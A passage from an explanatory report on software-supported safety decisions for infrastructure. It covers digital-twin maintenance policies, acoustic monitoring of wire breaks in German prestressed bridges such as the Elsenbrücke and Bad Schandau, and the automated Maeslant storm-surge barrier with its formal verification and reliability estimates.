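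The rewards also reflect a judgment about safety. The heaviest penalty for poor condition, 250 points a step, equals the deduction for one repair, and there is no separate penalty for a collapse or for deaths. A weighting factor determines how heavily condition counts relative to revenue and repair costs. Torzoni and colleagues set it to 1 for this bridge and describe it as a way to tune the balance between avoiding and accepting risk. An owner or regulator would normally decide that balance, but in this design it is a software parameter.

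Torzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are not based on real data, but argue that actual values are usually easy to find because public agencies and companies publish lists of services and costs. This is plausible for the price of a repair, but much less so for the cost of leaving a bridge damaged for another month, which price lists don't include.

The designers also chose which actions the twin can recommend. They did not include closing the bridge, slowing the trains, sending an inspector, or setting a limit of 20 tonnes per axle instead of 18. When the readings are puzzling, a competent engineer would probably send someone to look, but the twin can only recommend running trains or a complete repair.

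The assumed deterioration rates affect both the diagnosis and the action. In the earlier example with invented error rates, assuming a 10% chance of moving up a band instead of 3% would have raised the probability of the worse band to 67% after a single reading. Whether one reading is enough to change the estimate therefore depends on the assumed rate.

At Hörnefors the assumed rates were also wrong in a way that favoured restricting the bridge to lighter trains. In the twin's model, this restriction reduced the chance of further damage by 70%. The researchers simulated the real bridge with a separate damage process, which they deliberately hid from the twin. In that process, the restriction reduced the average growth of damage by about 37%, from 1.5 to 0.95 percentage points a step. They found that a forecast made early in the run was too optimistic about deterioration.

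Finally, they computed the policy as if the sensors revealed the state accurately. The networks are wrong in about one of every twelve readings. The Bayesian update corrects some of these errors, but the policy doesn't account for the rest. Confusing the 45–55% band with the 55–65% band doesn't change the action, because the policy restricts the trains in both, but confusing 55–65% with 65–75% can trigger or postpone a repair.

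Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good the decisions are. Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of surrogate models, which researchers commonly judge by their predictions in offline tests rather than by what they contribute to later decisions. In Torzoni and colleagues' other test, on a simulated L-shaped beam, the twin twice placed the damage one band too high and so recommended a minor repair that the beam did not need. All these figures come from simulated structures, and such networks may perform differently on real ones.

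### Planning when the state is uncertain

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the assumption that the state is known and assumes instead that the decision-maker has only imperfect evidence of it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A POMDP policy assigns an action to each belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. It can therefore treat a bridge that is certainly in fair condition differently from one that is probably sound but possibly critical.

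Suppose a bridge is sound with probability 0.7 and critical with probability 0.3. Carrying on without repair costs nothing if the bridge is sound and 1,000 units if it is critical, while a repair costs 100 in either case. If the owner acts only on the more probable state, she carries on, at an expected cost of 300. If she weighs both possibilities, she chooses the repair, because it costs only 100. If a reliable inspection costs 10, inspecting first is better still, because she then repairs the bridge only if it is critical, at an expected cost of 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40.

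Torzoni and colleagues' twin estimates the probability of each possible state of the structure, but it takes the most probable action under a policy computed for known states. Such a policy would never select an inspection, even if the designers added one to the list of possible actions, because the calculation treats the information as already available. A full POMDP solution can compare the cost of an inspection with the errors it would prevent.

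POMDPs are much harder to solve. A bridge with 37 states has infinitely many possible beliefs, and exact solutions are generally feasible only for very small problems. POMDPs also require a model of how the structure deteriorates, what each repair achieves and how measurements relate to the true condition. Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2023), in *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning*, name the lack of such models as a main reason practical applications are rare.

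A year earlier, the same group had estimated a complete model from real data on railway track. For *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning*, Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2022) worked with Swiss Federal Railways (SBB). A measuring vehicle had recorded the track's geometry at least twice a year between 2008 and 2018, and maintenance logs recorded the work done on each section. The researchers used the measurements to calculate the track's roughness over long distances, which is related to damage in the ground beneath it. They assembled 62 time series, each with 20 roughness values and the action taken at each step.

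The model has four hidden conditions, from very good to very bad. The railway can do nothing, tamp the track (pack the stones under it with a machine), or renew the foundation and tamp as well. Tamping costs 50 units, and renewal with tamping costs between 2,050 and 4,050, depending on the condition.

Ten years of data cannot determine the deterioration rates precisely, so the researchers estimated a range of plausible models, represented by 12,000 samples. They then compared two ways of planning, initially assuming that the railway knows the true condition. One uses only the average estimate of each rate, and the other uses all the samples to find the actions that perform best on average.

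| Track condition | Cost of the condition per half-year | Best action using average rates | Best action across all plausible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 100 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Good | 200 | Tamp | Tamp |
| Bad | 1,000 | Renew and tamp | Tamp |
| Very bad | 8,000 | Renew and tamp | Renew and tamp |

For bad track, the recommendation changes from a job costing 3,370 units to one costing 50, although the data and the assumed costs are identical. Yet in simulation, the two policies have average lifetime costs of 13,493 and 13,377 units, a difference of less than 1%. A manager who saw only the recommendation for bad track would not know how close the choice was. Showing her how the alternatives compare would help, because when the expected costs are this close she can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as crew availability.

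In the railway simulation, the second policy cost an average of 14,526 units when the condition had to be inferred from roughness, about 9% more than when it was fully known. The policy based on average rates cost 14,478, a difference too small to establish from the simulations. Relying on a single plausible model was riskier. The worst of five such policies cost 16,497 units, more than the 16,072 for tamping every section every six months regardless of its condition.

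To keep the computation manageable, Arcieri and colleagues used an approximation that assumes all uncertainty about the track's condition will disappear after one step. Like the policy for known states, it never chooses an action to gain information. This does little harm here because the measuring vehicle supplies new readings anyway and the track changes slowly. It would be a more serious problem for a bridge owner who has to decide whether to order an inspection.

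The data are real, but the costs come from simulations of the fitted model, so they show how the policies would perform if that model were right. The researchers also used only track that crews went on to maintain in 2019. That track may have been in worse condition than the rest of the network, and if so, the model would overestimate how fast an average section deteriorates.

Their experience with costs contradicts the optimism of Torzoni and colleagues. The operator could generally state the price of each action, but pricing each condition was "a far more difficult task" because the price has to cover delays, accidents at work, environmental costs and the risk of derailment. The researchers discussed the figures with SBB and settled on 8,000 units for very bad track, eight times the figure for bad track. Much of the resulting policy depends on these condition costs, which the researchers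 call crucial for justifying spending on maintenance.

### Learning deterioration rates in service

A twin can also correct its assumed deterioration rates as it observes the structure. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026; first published December 2025) gives the Hörnefors twin this ability. The updated twin keeps the ten sensors, the 37 states and the trained networks, and adds a minor repair to the list of actions.

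The twin learns by counting how damage changes at each step. Under normal running, it starts with counts of 10 for damage staying in the same band, 7 for moving up one band and 4 for moving up two. These counts represent prior knowledge equivalent to 21 observed steps. Each new step adds one to the appropriate count. If the next 20 steps added 5, 10 and 5, the counts would become 15, 17 and 9, and the estimated chance of staying in the same band would fall from 48% to 37%. The twin keeps separate counts for restricted running and for minor repairs. After each update, it recomputes the policy for the rest of the bridge's planned life.

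The researchers ran 100 simulations of 60 steps each. The adaptive twin earned 17% more total reward than one that kept its initial rates. The gain came from better choices of action, since the adaptive twin tracked the damage only slightly more accurately (93.6% against 93.15%). The similar accuracy is unsurprising because both twins used the same networks.

The initial deterioration rates were already close to those of the simulated bridge, but the initial rates for minor repairs underestimated how well they work. They gave a minor repair a 41% chance of improving the condition by two bands, when the true chance was about 75%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning that this cheaper repair works well.

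The bridge never reached the failure level, a stiffness loss of 80%, under either twin in any of the 100 runs, so the experiment is evidence of lower management costs but not of greater safety. However, Varetti and colleagues report that a twin with fixed rates can allow a failure when its initial assumptions are far from the truth, which is when learning should help most.

Learning can also introduce errors, because the twin counts changes in its estimate of the bridge's state rather than in the actual state. If the networks consistently miss damage in one region, the counts will show little deterioration and the policy will become less cautious. Varetti and colleagues assume that the estimate is accurate enough to treat the state as known, and acknowledge that this can lead to poor decisions when the networks are less accurate.

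Old data can also slow the response to a sudden change. After several hundred uneventful steps, a few steps of rapid damage barely alter the proportions. Varetti and colleagues mention gradually discounting old observations as future work. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own method. The calculated uncertainty about the average stress shrinks with every new batch of data, even if the new readings are anomalous, so the software could report its lowest uncertainty just as the bridge began to behave differently.

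The designers' choices still influence the adaptive twin. Varetti and colleagues reduced the reward for restricted running from 27 to 18 points, the change that would have eliminated restriction from the earlier policy. They also note that designers can make the twin more or less cautious by choosing which summary of the learned rates it plans with, such as the most probable values or more pessimistic ones.

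As the simulation approached the planned end of the bridge's life, the twin became less likely to recommend a full repair for the same amount of damage, because the owner would have little time left to benefit from it. This is sensible if demolition takes place on schedule, but owners could easily miss the effect. If they postpone demolition and nobody changes the date in the software, the twin will have been less likely to recommend full repairs for a bridge that still has years of use left.

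An adaptive policy raises the same approval problem as a learned trigger level. The original Hörnefors policy is a fixed table with one action for each of 37 states, so an engineer could review every line before the twin entered service. An engineer cannot review a policy in advance if it changes after every update. To keep control of the threshold at which repair begins, the owner could require the software to report every change to it and to keep using the old value until an engineer accepts the new one.

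## Bridges kept open on condition that they are monitored

The Hörnefors policies have run only in simulation. On real roads, several German authorities apply a much simpler rule, called conditional operation. A damaged or suspect bridge stays in use as long as monitoring continues and the readings stay within set limits. Owners use this rule mainly for older prestressed concrete bridges, whose steel may be breaking where inspectors can't see it.

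The rule protects people only if sensors can detect the damage early enough:

detection time + confirmation time + closing time < warning time.

The warning time is the period between the first detectable damage and the collapse. In a structure that sags and cracks before it fails, the warning time may be months or years, but nobody can be sure that it is that long for these bridges.

### Why prestressing steel can fail without warning

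Concrete resists compression well but cracks easily when pulled. In prestressed concrete, builders stretch high-strength steel wires along a girder and anchor them so that the wires squeeze the concrete. Traffic has to overcome this compression before the concrete cracks. The wires lie in bundles called tendons, usually inside a duct filled with mortar to protect the steel.

Stress corrosion cracking attacks wires that are under tension. Hydrogen enters the metal and makes it brittle, so the wire snaps without stretching first. *Überwachung auf Spanndrahtbrüche an der Elsenbrücke in Berlin mittels der Schallemissionsanalyse* (Löhr, Kleeberg and Saloga, 2022) explains that corrosion before the duct is filled with mortar usually plays a part, and that wires can still break long afterwards. At the Elsenbrücke, a road bridge over the Spree in Berlin, the wires were left for five to six months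 before the ducts were filled. The wires are also a type prone to this damage, made at the East German steelworks in Hennigsdorf.

A broken wire loses its force only near the break, because the mortar grips it again further along. Slides by the engineering firm KHP, *Bauwerksuntersuchungen an Betonbrücken mit spannungsrisskorrosionsgefährdetem Spannstahl*, point out that the neighbouring wires then carry more stress, which can start a chain reaction. If m of n wires have broken at the same cross-section and the others take over their whole force, the stress in each remaining wire rises by the factor

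n / (n − m).

Each Elsenbrücke tendon has 532 wires. Ten breaks at one spot would raise the stress in the remaining wires there by about 1.9%, and a hundred would raise it by about 23%. Ten breaks spread along the bridge would matter far less, so engineers need to know how many wires break and where.

Little of this damage is visible from outside. While enough wires remain to keep the concrete compressed, the girder barely sags and bending cracks stay closed. The re-anchored wires push the concrete apart sideways, so KHP treats lengthwise cracks along a tendon as a warning sign, but these cracks may not appear in time. Käding, Schacht and colleagues note in *Schallemissionsmonitoring an einer Spannbetonbrücke in Deutschland* that a bridge seems intact until its concrete cracks, and that in the worst case it fails all at once.

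On 11 September 2024, about 100 metres of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe. The section belonged to deck c, one of three parallel decks. According to idw's *Brücken zuverlässig überwachen* (2026), an expert report found that moisture had started stress corrosion cracking during construction, and that the damage progressed for decades until the structure failed. Crews demolished the rest of deck c to clear the river before an approaching flood. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) report that nobody knew how badly decks a and b were damaged, so engineers monitored them for breaking wires until the authorities decided what to do with them.

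Saxony then reviewed the 2,514 bridges on its state and federal roads. In *Zwischenbericht zu sächsischen Brücken* (2024), the economics ministry (Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft, Arbeit, Energie und Klimaschutz) named Hennigsdorf steel as a possible main cause of the collapse. It listed 19 bridges for closer study but stressed that they were not automatically in danger of collapse. One of them crosses the Elbe at Bad Schandau, upstream of Dresden.

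### Listening for breaking wires

When a wire snaps, a few centimetres of it lose their tension at once. The released energy spreads through the steel and concrete as an elastic wave, which a sensor on the surface can detect. Acoustic emission monitoring records these waves continuously.

The wave from a breaking wire fades as it travels, which limits how far apart the sensors can be. Käding, Schacht and Marx measured this loss by cutting wires in girders salvaged from three demolished bridges (*Erfahrungen zum Dämpfungsverhalten impulsartiger, energiereicher Signale an Spannbetonkonstruktionen*, 2023). Frequencies below 10 kHz lost about 4.9 decibels per metre, and those between 40 and 50 kHz lost about 10.5. Over eight metres, the losses would be about 39 and 84 decibels. Low-frequency sensors can therefore be placed further apart, so an owner needs fewer of them.

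Software locates the break from the arrival times. Suppose two sensors sit a distance d apart along a girder, and the wave travels at speed v. If it reaches one sensor a time Δt before the other, the break lies at

x = (d − v Δt) / 2

from the sensor it reached first. At the Elsenbrücke, Löhr and colleagues measured a speed of 2,300 metres per second. With sensors 12 metres apart and a delay of two thousandths of a second, the break would be 3.7 metres from the nearer sensor. In their tests, the error was at most 15% of the sensor spacing, or about 1.8 metres here.

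Traffic and construction work also make noise, so the software at the Elsenbrücke reports a possible wire break only if the signal is strong enough, falls within a permitted frequency range and reaches at least three sensors along the same girder. To find out what a real break sounds like in this bridge, engineers opened a tendon, ground down some of the wires until they snapped, and recorded the sound.

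Locating a wire break takes only arithmetic, and people chose the Elsenbrücke's alarm conditions, so none of this requires machine learning. A learned program can help sort the signals, however. For the Stennertbrücke in Hagen, where monitoring began in 2018, Käding and colleagues developed a classifier from 24 recorded wire breaks and more than 6,000 signals from traffic and other noise. The classifier assigns each signal to a category and was intended for real-time evaluation. Their presentation doesn't say what kind of classifier it was.

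Twenty-four breaks are a small sample. Even a classifier that recognised all 24 could, at 95% confidence, miss up to about 12% of future breaks. The system also collected more than a terabyte of data in six months, and with that much data even a low error rate can produce regular false alarms. If the classifier mistook one noise signal in 2,000 for a break, 10,000 noise signals a day would produce five false alarms. Requiring several sensors to give the same location removes many of these. By March 2019, the team had found no sign of a wire break at the Stennertbrücke.

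Signals that meet fixed criteria can also need further checking. *Erfahrungssammlung Monitoring für Brückenbauwerke*, a collection of cases from Germany's federal highway research institute (Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen), describes a three-span bridge from 1954 with steel bars as tendons. In March 2021, the bridge's monitoring system located events that met all the criteria but had waveforms untypical of a breaking bar. At the time of the report, the engineers had found no bar breaks there.

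### The Elsenbrücke in Berlin

In the summer of 2018, a routine inspection of the Elsenbrücke found a crack about 25 metres long and up to 1.8 millimetres wide in one of the bridge's two parallel decks. The authorities immediately closed that deck and moved all traffic to the other, which then carried far more vehicles than before. The second deck was much less damaged but had the same design and the same kind of steel.

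The bridge stayed open under three kinds of monitoring. Lasers measured how far the deck sagged, 59 acoustic sensors checked for wire breaks, and every 14 days an inspector examined the structure and tapped the concrete with a hammer.

When a signal meets the alarm conditions, the software emails the monitoring team and marks a "possible wire break" on a website. The team has 48 hours to decide whether a wire broke. It checks whether the wave reached the sensors in the right order and whether the signal strengths fit the distances. It also compares the signal with one that engineers produced earlier by firing a spring-loaded punch at the nearest test point. If the team confirms the break, it emails the client.

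By 21 December 2021 the team had confirmed ten breaks, all in two of the four girder webs and with no significant clustering in time or place. Löhr and colleagues report hardly any false alarms, even though crews were demolishing the adjacent deck. Two of the three authors work for the firm that ran the monitoring, so the judgment isn't independent, but the client would have noticed frequent false alarms.

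A 48-hour delay seems reasonable as long as the breaks stay scattered, because ten breaks are less than 0.5% of the 2,128 wires in the four webs. It would have been much harder to defend at the bridge by the Altstädter Bahnhof in Brandenburg an der Havel, which had similar tendons with 392 wires each. The authorities closed that bridge to traffic in December 2019, yet its 75 sensors recorded 111 wire breaks between June 2020 and May 2021, or one every three to four days. If breaks occurred at random at that rate, another would follow within 48 hours about 46% of the time. The Bundesanstalt credits the monitoring with keeping the routes under the bridge safely in use until it was demolished.

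In all these cases, acoustic monitoring detects only the wires that break while it is running. Engineers have to open the concrete to find out how many broke earlier, and they can do that in only a few places. The sensors therefore track the loss of strength from an unknown starting point.

### Closure and load test at Bad Schandau

The Elbe bridge at Bad Schandau dates from 1977, and no other road crossing in the area could replace it. In November 2024, a special inspection found cracks and rust stains along the tendon beneath the girder. The inspectors could not rule out advanced stress corrosion, as Fritsch, Mosig and colleagues (2025) recount in *Verdachtsfall Spannungsrisskorrosion*, and the road authority closed the bridge on 6 November.

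Steel samples showed signs of stress corrosion but only limited damage. Calculations could give only an estimate of how much strength the whole bridge had lost, so Saxony's infrastructure ministry announced a load test that would cost about 300,000 euros and shorten the investigation by several months (Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung, *Brückentest der anderen Art*, 2025).

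The engineers first calculated a target load that would strain the bridge as much as the heaviest permitted traffic, including the required safety margins and extreme temperatures. They planned to increase the load in steps towards this target and stop at the first sign of damage. Acoustic sensors would detect breaking wires, and optical fibres would measure strain and cracks, as the ministry explained in *Sechsachser, Versuchsleitstand, Gewichte* (2025).

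Because the bridge might collapse without warning, nobody was to be on it when the load reached a new level. An operator on the bank steered a heavy transporter across by remote control, and crews added weights after each successful crossing. According to TU Dresden's *Load tests on the Elbe bridge in Bad Schandau* (2025), the transporter was to reach a total weight of 80 tonnes. A forklift would then distribute more weights on the deck, without exceeding the load level the bridge had already withstood. The goal for the first day was a total of 280 tonnes.

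The team had reserved 1 to 3 April 2025 for the test. It finished all five load positions in the first two days and saw no outward sign of a critical condition. Independent checking engineers then reviewed the results before the road authority decided whether to open the bridge. The ministry set out this sequence in *Elbebrücke in Bad Schandau auf die Probe gestellt* (2025). The independent review mattered because the other roles were concentrated. Steffen Marx, who heads the concrete structures institute at TU Dresden, led the test and is a partner in MKP, the firm that investigated the bridge. Marx's team also installed the sensors.

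A load test supplies the starting point that acoustic monitoring lacks, because it shows what the bridge could carry on the day of the test, whatever had happened to the wires before. Corrosion continues after a successful test, so monitoring is still needed to track later losses. The load test can also be used to validate a model.

### Reopening in stages

The bridge reopened on 10 April 2025 to cyclists and vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes, although some of the conditions had not yet been settled. In *Freie Fahrt* (2025), the ministry said that measurements under traffic would help to set limit values and the intervals between special inspections. It also said that nobody could yet reliably predict how long the bridge would last, and that the ministry expected to have to replace it.

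By September, further calculations had shown that the bridge had reserves beyond the 7.5-tonne limit and would remain safe for at least another year even if more wires broke, according to the ministry's *Elbebrücke Bad Schandau* (2025). On 12 November the limit rose to 30 tonnes, allowing buses and many lorries to cross again. Lorries must stay 50 metres apart so that their weights don't add up on one span. The ministry based this step on the structural investigation, new calculations and measurements taken since the load test, according to *Fahrzeuge bis 30 Tonnen dürfen Elbebrücke in Bad Schandau wieder queren* (2025).

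In March 2026 the ministry announced in *Baubeginn für Behelfsbrücke über Bahngleise ab Mai* (2026) that it would finish reviewing the Elbe bridge's 30-tonne limit by May, after which the bridge could carry unrestricted traffic. On 6 May, however, vehicles above 30 tonnes still had to take the diversion. According to *B 172, Brückenprüfung an der Elbebrücke Bad Schandau* (2026), the state road authority, the Landesamt für Straßenbau und Verkehr, was then preparing a major inspection and an extension of the monitoring system. The temporary bridge that Die Sachsen News reported on in *Bad Schandau* (2026) is due to open in early 2027 and will temporarily replace a neighbouring bridge over the railway, while the Elbe bridge remains in use.

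### Who gets the alarm and who closes the bridge

These systems are at the alarm level on the scale from reporting to acting. The software sends the alarm automatically, and people take every later step.

| Bridge | Trigger | Who hears of it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsenbrücke | Strong signal in the permitted frequency range at three or more sensors | Monitoring team automatically, client after confirmation | Team decides within 48 hours whether a wire broke |
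| Altstädter Bahnhof | Sound typical of a wire break | Measurement contractor, then bridge inspectors | Inspectors examine the spot at close range |
| Three-span bridge from 1954 | Sound typical of a bar break | Monitoring engineers, then structural engineer, then regional authority | Regional authority is responsible for the response |

The alarm at the Elbe bridge is known only in outline. In October 2025 the road authority announced acoustic monitoring for the neighbouring railway bridge in *Mehr Sicherheit für Bad Schandau* (2025). As on the Elbe bridge, that system detects wire breaks, evaluates the data at once and raises an automatic alarm at critical events. The ministry describes an early warning system that allows immediate action. If the bridge's behaviour changes, officials will review the permitted loads at short notice.

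The announcements of the reopening and the 30-tonne limit don't specify a numerical trigger level, who receives alerts or how quickly the bridge must be closed. They mention no barrier or traffic light controlled by the sensors, so closure appears to depend on a person. The public can't check how quickly that person could act at night, which is an important part of the safety case.

The ministry's estimate of at least one safe year relaxes the time limit considerably. Engineers would receive about four updated quarterly evaluations from the monitoring in that time, in addition to any automatic alarm. But the estimate is calculated, and if the wires fail faster than the calculation assumes, the quarterly evaluations may come too late and safety would depend on the alarm.

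At Bad Schandau, the measurements also helped to justify raising the weight limit, so months without adverse findings helped heavier vehicles gain access. The system therefore has some effective authority even when it sends no alerts. An absence of alerts can be good evidence. If a system detects 90% of breaks and misses the rest independently of each other, the chance that it would miss five in a row is one in 100,000. However, a badly chosen threshold could make it miss all five for the same reason, and the record would look the same.

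### Written rules

German rules specifically cover steel prone to stress corrosion. Käding and colleagues list a 1990 recommendation for road bridges, which calls for checks of individual cross-sections, and a 2011 instruction based on a probabilistic check. The railway's 2017 instruction also covers monitoring. In their view, the conventional procedures are often inconclusive or leave replacement as the only option, and monitoring can help in these cases. Their firm sells such monitoring, but the Stennertbrücke supports their view, since its owner could neither prove it safe by conventional means nor replace it quickly.

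In the United Kingdom, CS 470, the standard for managing sub-standard highway structures, allows monitoring as an interim measure until a bridge is strengthened, restricted or replaced. Löhr and colleagues cite a British highways guideline from 2006 that already included acoustic monitoring for wire breaks.

China's rules for monitoring highway bridges use graded alarms, so that the response can grow with the severity of the reading. Grades suit quantities that rise gradually, such as deflection or strain. A wire break is a single event, so a graded scheme would have to count breaks and look at where they occur. One confirmed break might call for an inspection, several close together for a lower weight limit, and several with a new lengthwise crack for closure. Löhr and colleagues support the principle, since they regard a sudden local increase in breaks as a strong sign that a critical state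 is near. Setting the thresholds is harder, because the number of wires already broken is unknown. Whoever sets them also makes part of the closure decision in advance.

### Benefits and risks

The strongest argument for conditional operation is the disruption that closure causes. Closing the first deck of the Elsenbrücke caused severe congestion even with the second deck open, and Bad Schandau relied on ferries and long diversions for five months. If a bridge is probably sound, closing it until its replacement is ready means years of such disruption to avoid a risk that may be small.

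Monitoring also finds damage that inspectors can't see. In Brandenburg, inspectors checked the places where sensors had detected wire breaks and found new cracks at only some of them. The other breaks had left no trace at the surface.

Yet none of these bridges was closed to traffic because of an acoustic alarm. Inspectors found the cracks that led to the closures at the Elsenbrücke and Bad Schandau, and the Brandenburg bridge was already shut when its monitoring began. The cases show that the sensors can detect wire breaks under real conditions, but not whether the whole process, from the first signal to clearing the road, is faster than a brittle collapse.

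A slower risk is that owners postpone replacement. Installing acoustic monitoring on three of the bridges in the Bundesanstalt's collection cost between 250,000 and 528,000 euros, and running it costs 40,000 to 150,000 euros a year. The new Elsenbrücke will cost about 50 million euros. At an interest rate of 3%, delaying that expense by a year saves 1.5 million euros, ten times the highest annual running cost. This ignores rising construction prices, but the incentive to delay is obvious. The three-span bridge from 1954 received a critical rating in 2012 and was still in use, under monitoring, about nine years later. Its monitoring is to continue until a replacement exists, with no fixed end date.

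At Bad Schandau, the ministry put off ordering a temporary bridge over the Elbe in September 2025 because the existing one was stronger than feared. It continued the planning and permitting so that it could build at short notice. This seems a sensible compromise, because if the preparations also stopped, an alarm would leave the region without a bridge or a plan for a temporary one.

A sensor failure matters more in acoustic monitoring than in most other monitoring, because the system never records a wire that breaks while it is down. If a deflection sensor stops for a week, its next reading still includes any sagging from that week. At Brandenburg's rate of wire breaks, an acoustic system would have missed about two breaks in a week's outage.

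The Elsenbrücke's designers provided backup power for at least 48 hours, and technicians test every sensor once a year by snapping a pencil lead beside it. The sensors are split between two measuring systems, each covering two webs, so if one system failed, half the girders would go unmonitored. Löhr and colleagues describe no rule for closing the bridge in that case. An owner who makes safety depend on monitoring needs a closure rule that includes a maximum outage length, a named person who can order the closure and a way to check the bridge before traffic returns.

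## Structures that software operates without human approval

On the monitored German bridges, software raises the alarm and people do everything that follows. At the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, software also decides whether to close the barrier and operates the gates. The barrier stands on the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal that connects Rotterdam's port with the North Sea, and has protected about two million people from storm surges since 1997. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can pass.

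### How the barrier closes

The Maeslant Barrier closes when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres above the Dutch datum (NAP, roughly mean sea level) at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht. This rule comes from *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that manages the barrier.

A computer system called BOS, the Dutch abbreviation for "decision and support system", applies this rule. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, describes how BOS collects data from weather and water stations, monitors the state of the barrier and simulates floods to forecast water levels. *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model*, by Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, lists the lower forecasts at which preparations start. At 2.30 metres the computer system switches from rest to operation, and at 2.60 metres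 Rijkswaterstaat calls its operational team to the site.

BOS sends its orders to BesW, a control system with one copy on each bank, which runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. BesW in turn directs BesL, which controls the locomobile, the machine that pushes each gate into the river. A closure has four main steps:

1. Water fills the docks until the gates float.
2. The dock doors open.
3. The locomobiles push the gates into the middle of the canal.
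4. Water enters the hollow gates, and they sink onto a sill on the canal bed.

When the barrier closes depends on the flow of the Rhine. If the flow is normal, the barrier closes when the sea reaches 2 metres above the datum. If the flow exceeds 6,000 cubic metres a second, the barrier closes at slack tide, which leaves room behind it for river water (Waasdorp, 2025, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*). In some storms the gates have to float up again to release river water and then close a second time. A needless closure blocks a major port, and a barrier that stays shut too long can cause a flood from the river.

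Before BOS orders more water into the docks, it sends a message to the harbour control centre. If the harbour does not confirm in time, BOS issues a warning and proceeds. Goorden and colleagues at first modelled the confirmation as a condition for continuing, but experts on the system corrected them.

The normal rule has seldom applied. Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues (2008) report in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods* that the barrier first operated autonomously on 11 November 2007. But Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues report that forecasts first exceeded the normal closing levels in December 2023, so the 2007 closure presumably used a lower level.

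### Why the designers excluded human decisions

The original contract allowed the barrier to fail at most once in 1,000 requests to close. According to Mooyaart's *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025), the contractor chose a fully automatic procedure to avoid failures from human error. Each subsystem was allowed only a small part of the total failure probability. Goorden and colleagues give a limit of 1 in 100,000 for wrongly failing to close or reopen, and *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001) gives less than one in a million per operation for the hydraulic drive and its controls.

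Human operators could hardly meet such limits. Waasdorp uses error rates from a handbook for nuclear power stations, which range from 0.001 for a highly trained operator noticing something simple to 0.6 for an untrained one diagnosing a complex fault. Even the lowest rate would use up the entire failure probability allowed for the barrier. The argument for automation holds only if the software and machinery fail much less often than that, and later analysts doubted that they did.

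Nobody has to approve a closure of the barrier, but the operational team monitors the automatic process and may intervene manually if necessary. Operators can send commands to BesW through their own interface and control individual devices locally where BesW allows it. They contribute to the barrier's reliability mainly by completing closures that the automatic system has failed to complete.

### Formal specification and proof

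BOS has the highest safety rating under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. To reach it, the developers in the 1990s used formal specification, a description in mathematical language of what a program must do. Such a description exposes gaps and contradictions that are easy to miss in ordinary prose. The developers used the language Z to describe the system's data and functions, and Promela to describe the order in which events may happen. A program then checked the Promela models of three critical subsystems, including the one that controls the barrier's equipment.

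The developers left the rules for when and how to operate the barrier as text and never formalised them. They also wrote the program code by hand, so it could differ from the specification. Madlener and colleagues later compared the code with the specification for the component that determines whether the water level is excessive, and found some discrepancies. Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) report this in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, but do not say whether the discrepancies could have affected a closure.

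Goorden and colleagues tried to fill the first gap for part of the rules. They described the equipment with 19 models and its permitted behaviour with 95 requirements, and a program derived a controller that satisfies all the requirements. Identifying the requirements was harder. The old documents listed the steps of a closure in order but often omitted the reasons for that order, so the researchers had to reconstruct those reasons with the system's experts. Few companies can still read the original Z and Promela specifications, which also makes BOS harder to replace.

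Beers and colleagues applied a newer method to BesW. They translated the 15,000 lines of low-level controller code in the design document into a model of about 5,000 lines. The model has about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, each a combination of conditions such as "dock flooded, door shut, one pump broken". Visiting them all at a million per second would take about 16 years, but the researchers' tools first simplify the model, and each check finished within 40 minutes.

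The researchers checked 40 properties. One states that the procedure for opening the dock door ends if and only if at least two switches indicate that the door is open. Of the 40, 36 held immediately and three held after the researchers corrected the wording or the model. Barrier experts had deliberately made one of those three false to test the method, which detected the error. The last property described a function that Rijkswaterstaat had already abandoned.

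The modelling also exposed a design fault. When some pumps malfunction, BesW can run more pumps at once than the electricity supply allows. An ordinary test could easily miss this fault because it appears only after certain failures.

A test shows what software did in the situations that someone tried. A proof of this kind covers every situation in the model, including rare combinations that nobody thought of testing. It still leaves several things out:

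- **The running code.** The proof concerns a model of the design document, and programmers can make mistakes when they turn the design into a working system.
- **Details that the model simplifies.** It uses a limited set of water levels, omits some combinations of pump and valve failures, and replaces precise timing with single actions.
- **Communication with BOS.** The model omits the protocol that carries the orders, and it assumes that BOS sends them in a sensible sequence.
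- **The decision to close.** BesW moves the barrier after BOS has decided, so the proof is no evidence that the forecast was right.

The proof is also limited to the chosen properties. One requested property was that the procedure for equalising the water levels would end once two gates in the dock door were open. It actually ends when the levels match or a timer runs out. The check corrected this mistaken belief only because someone had written it down. Rijkswaterstaat keeps the model secret for national security reasons, so outsiders can read the properties but cannot check the translation.

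### How likely the barrier is to fail to close

The barrier closes too rarely for its record to show how reliable it is. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 requests, Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 successful closures in a row, but it holds only one test closure a year. It relies instead on a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed closure back to combinations of smaller failures, which engineers use to calculate the probability of those combinations. The tree had 9,000 basic events in 2019, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a presentation by Rijkswaterstaat specialist Walraven (2019).

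The results have changed considerably with the assumptions.

| Date | Probability of failure to close | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 in 1,000 | Design requirement |
| 2003 | About 1 in 10 | New estimate |
| 2005 | 4 in 100 | Fault tree without rescue by staff |
| After 2006 | 1 in 100 | Relaxed requirement, now a legal limit |
| 2025 | 7 in 100 | Fault tree without rescue by staff |

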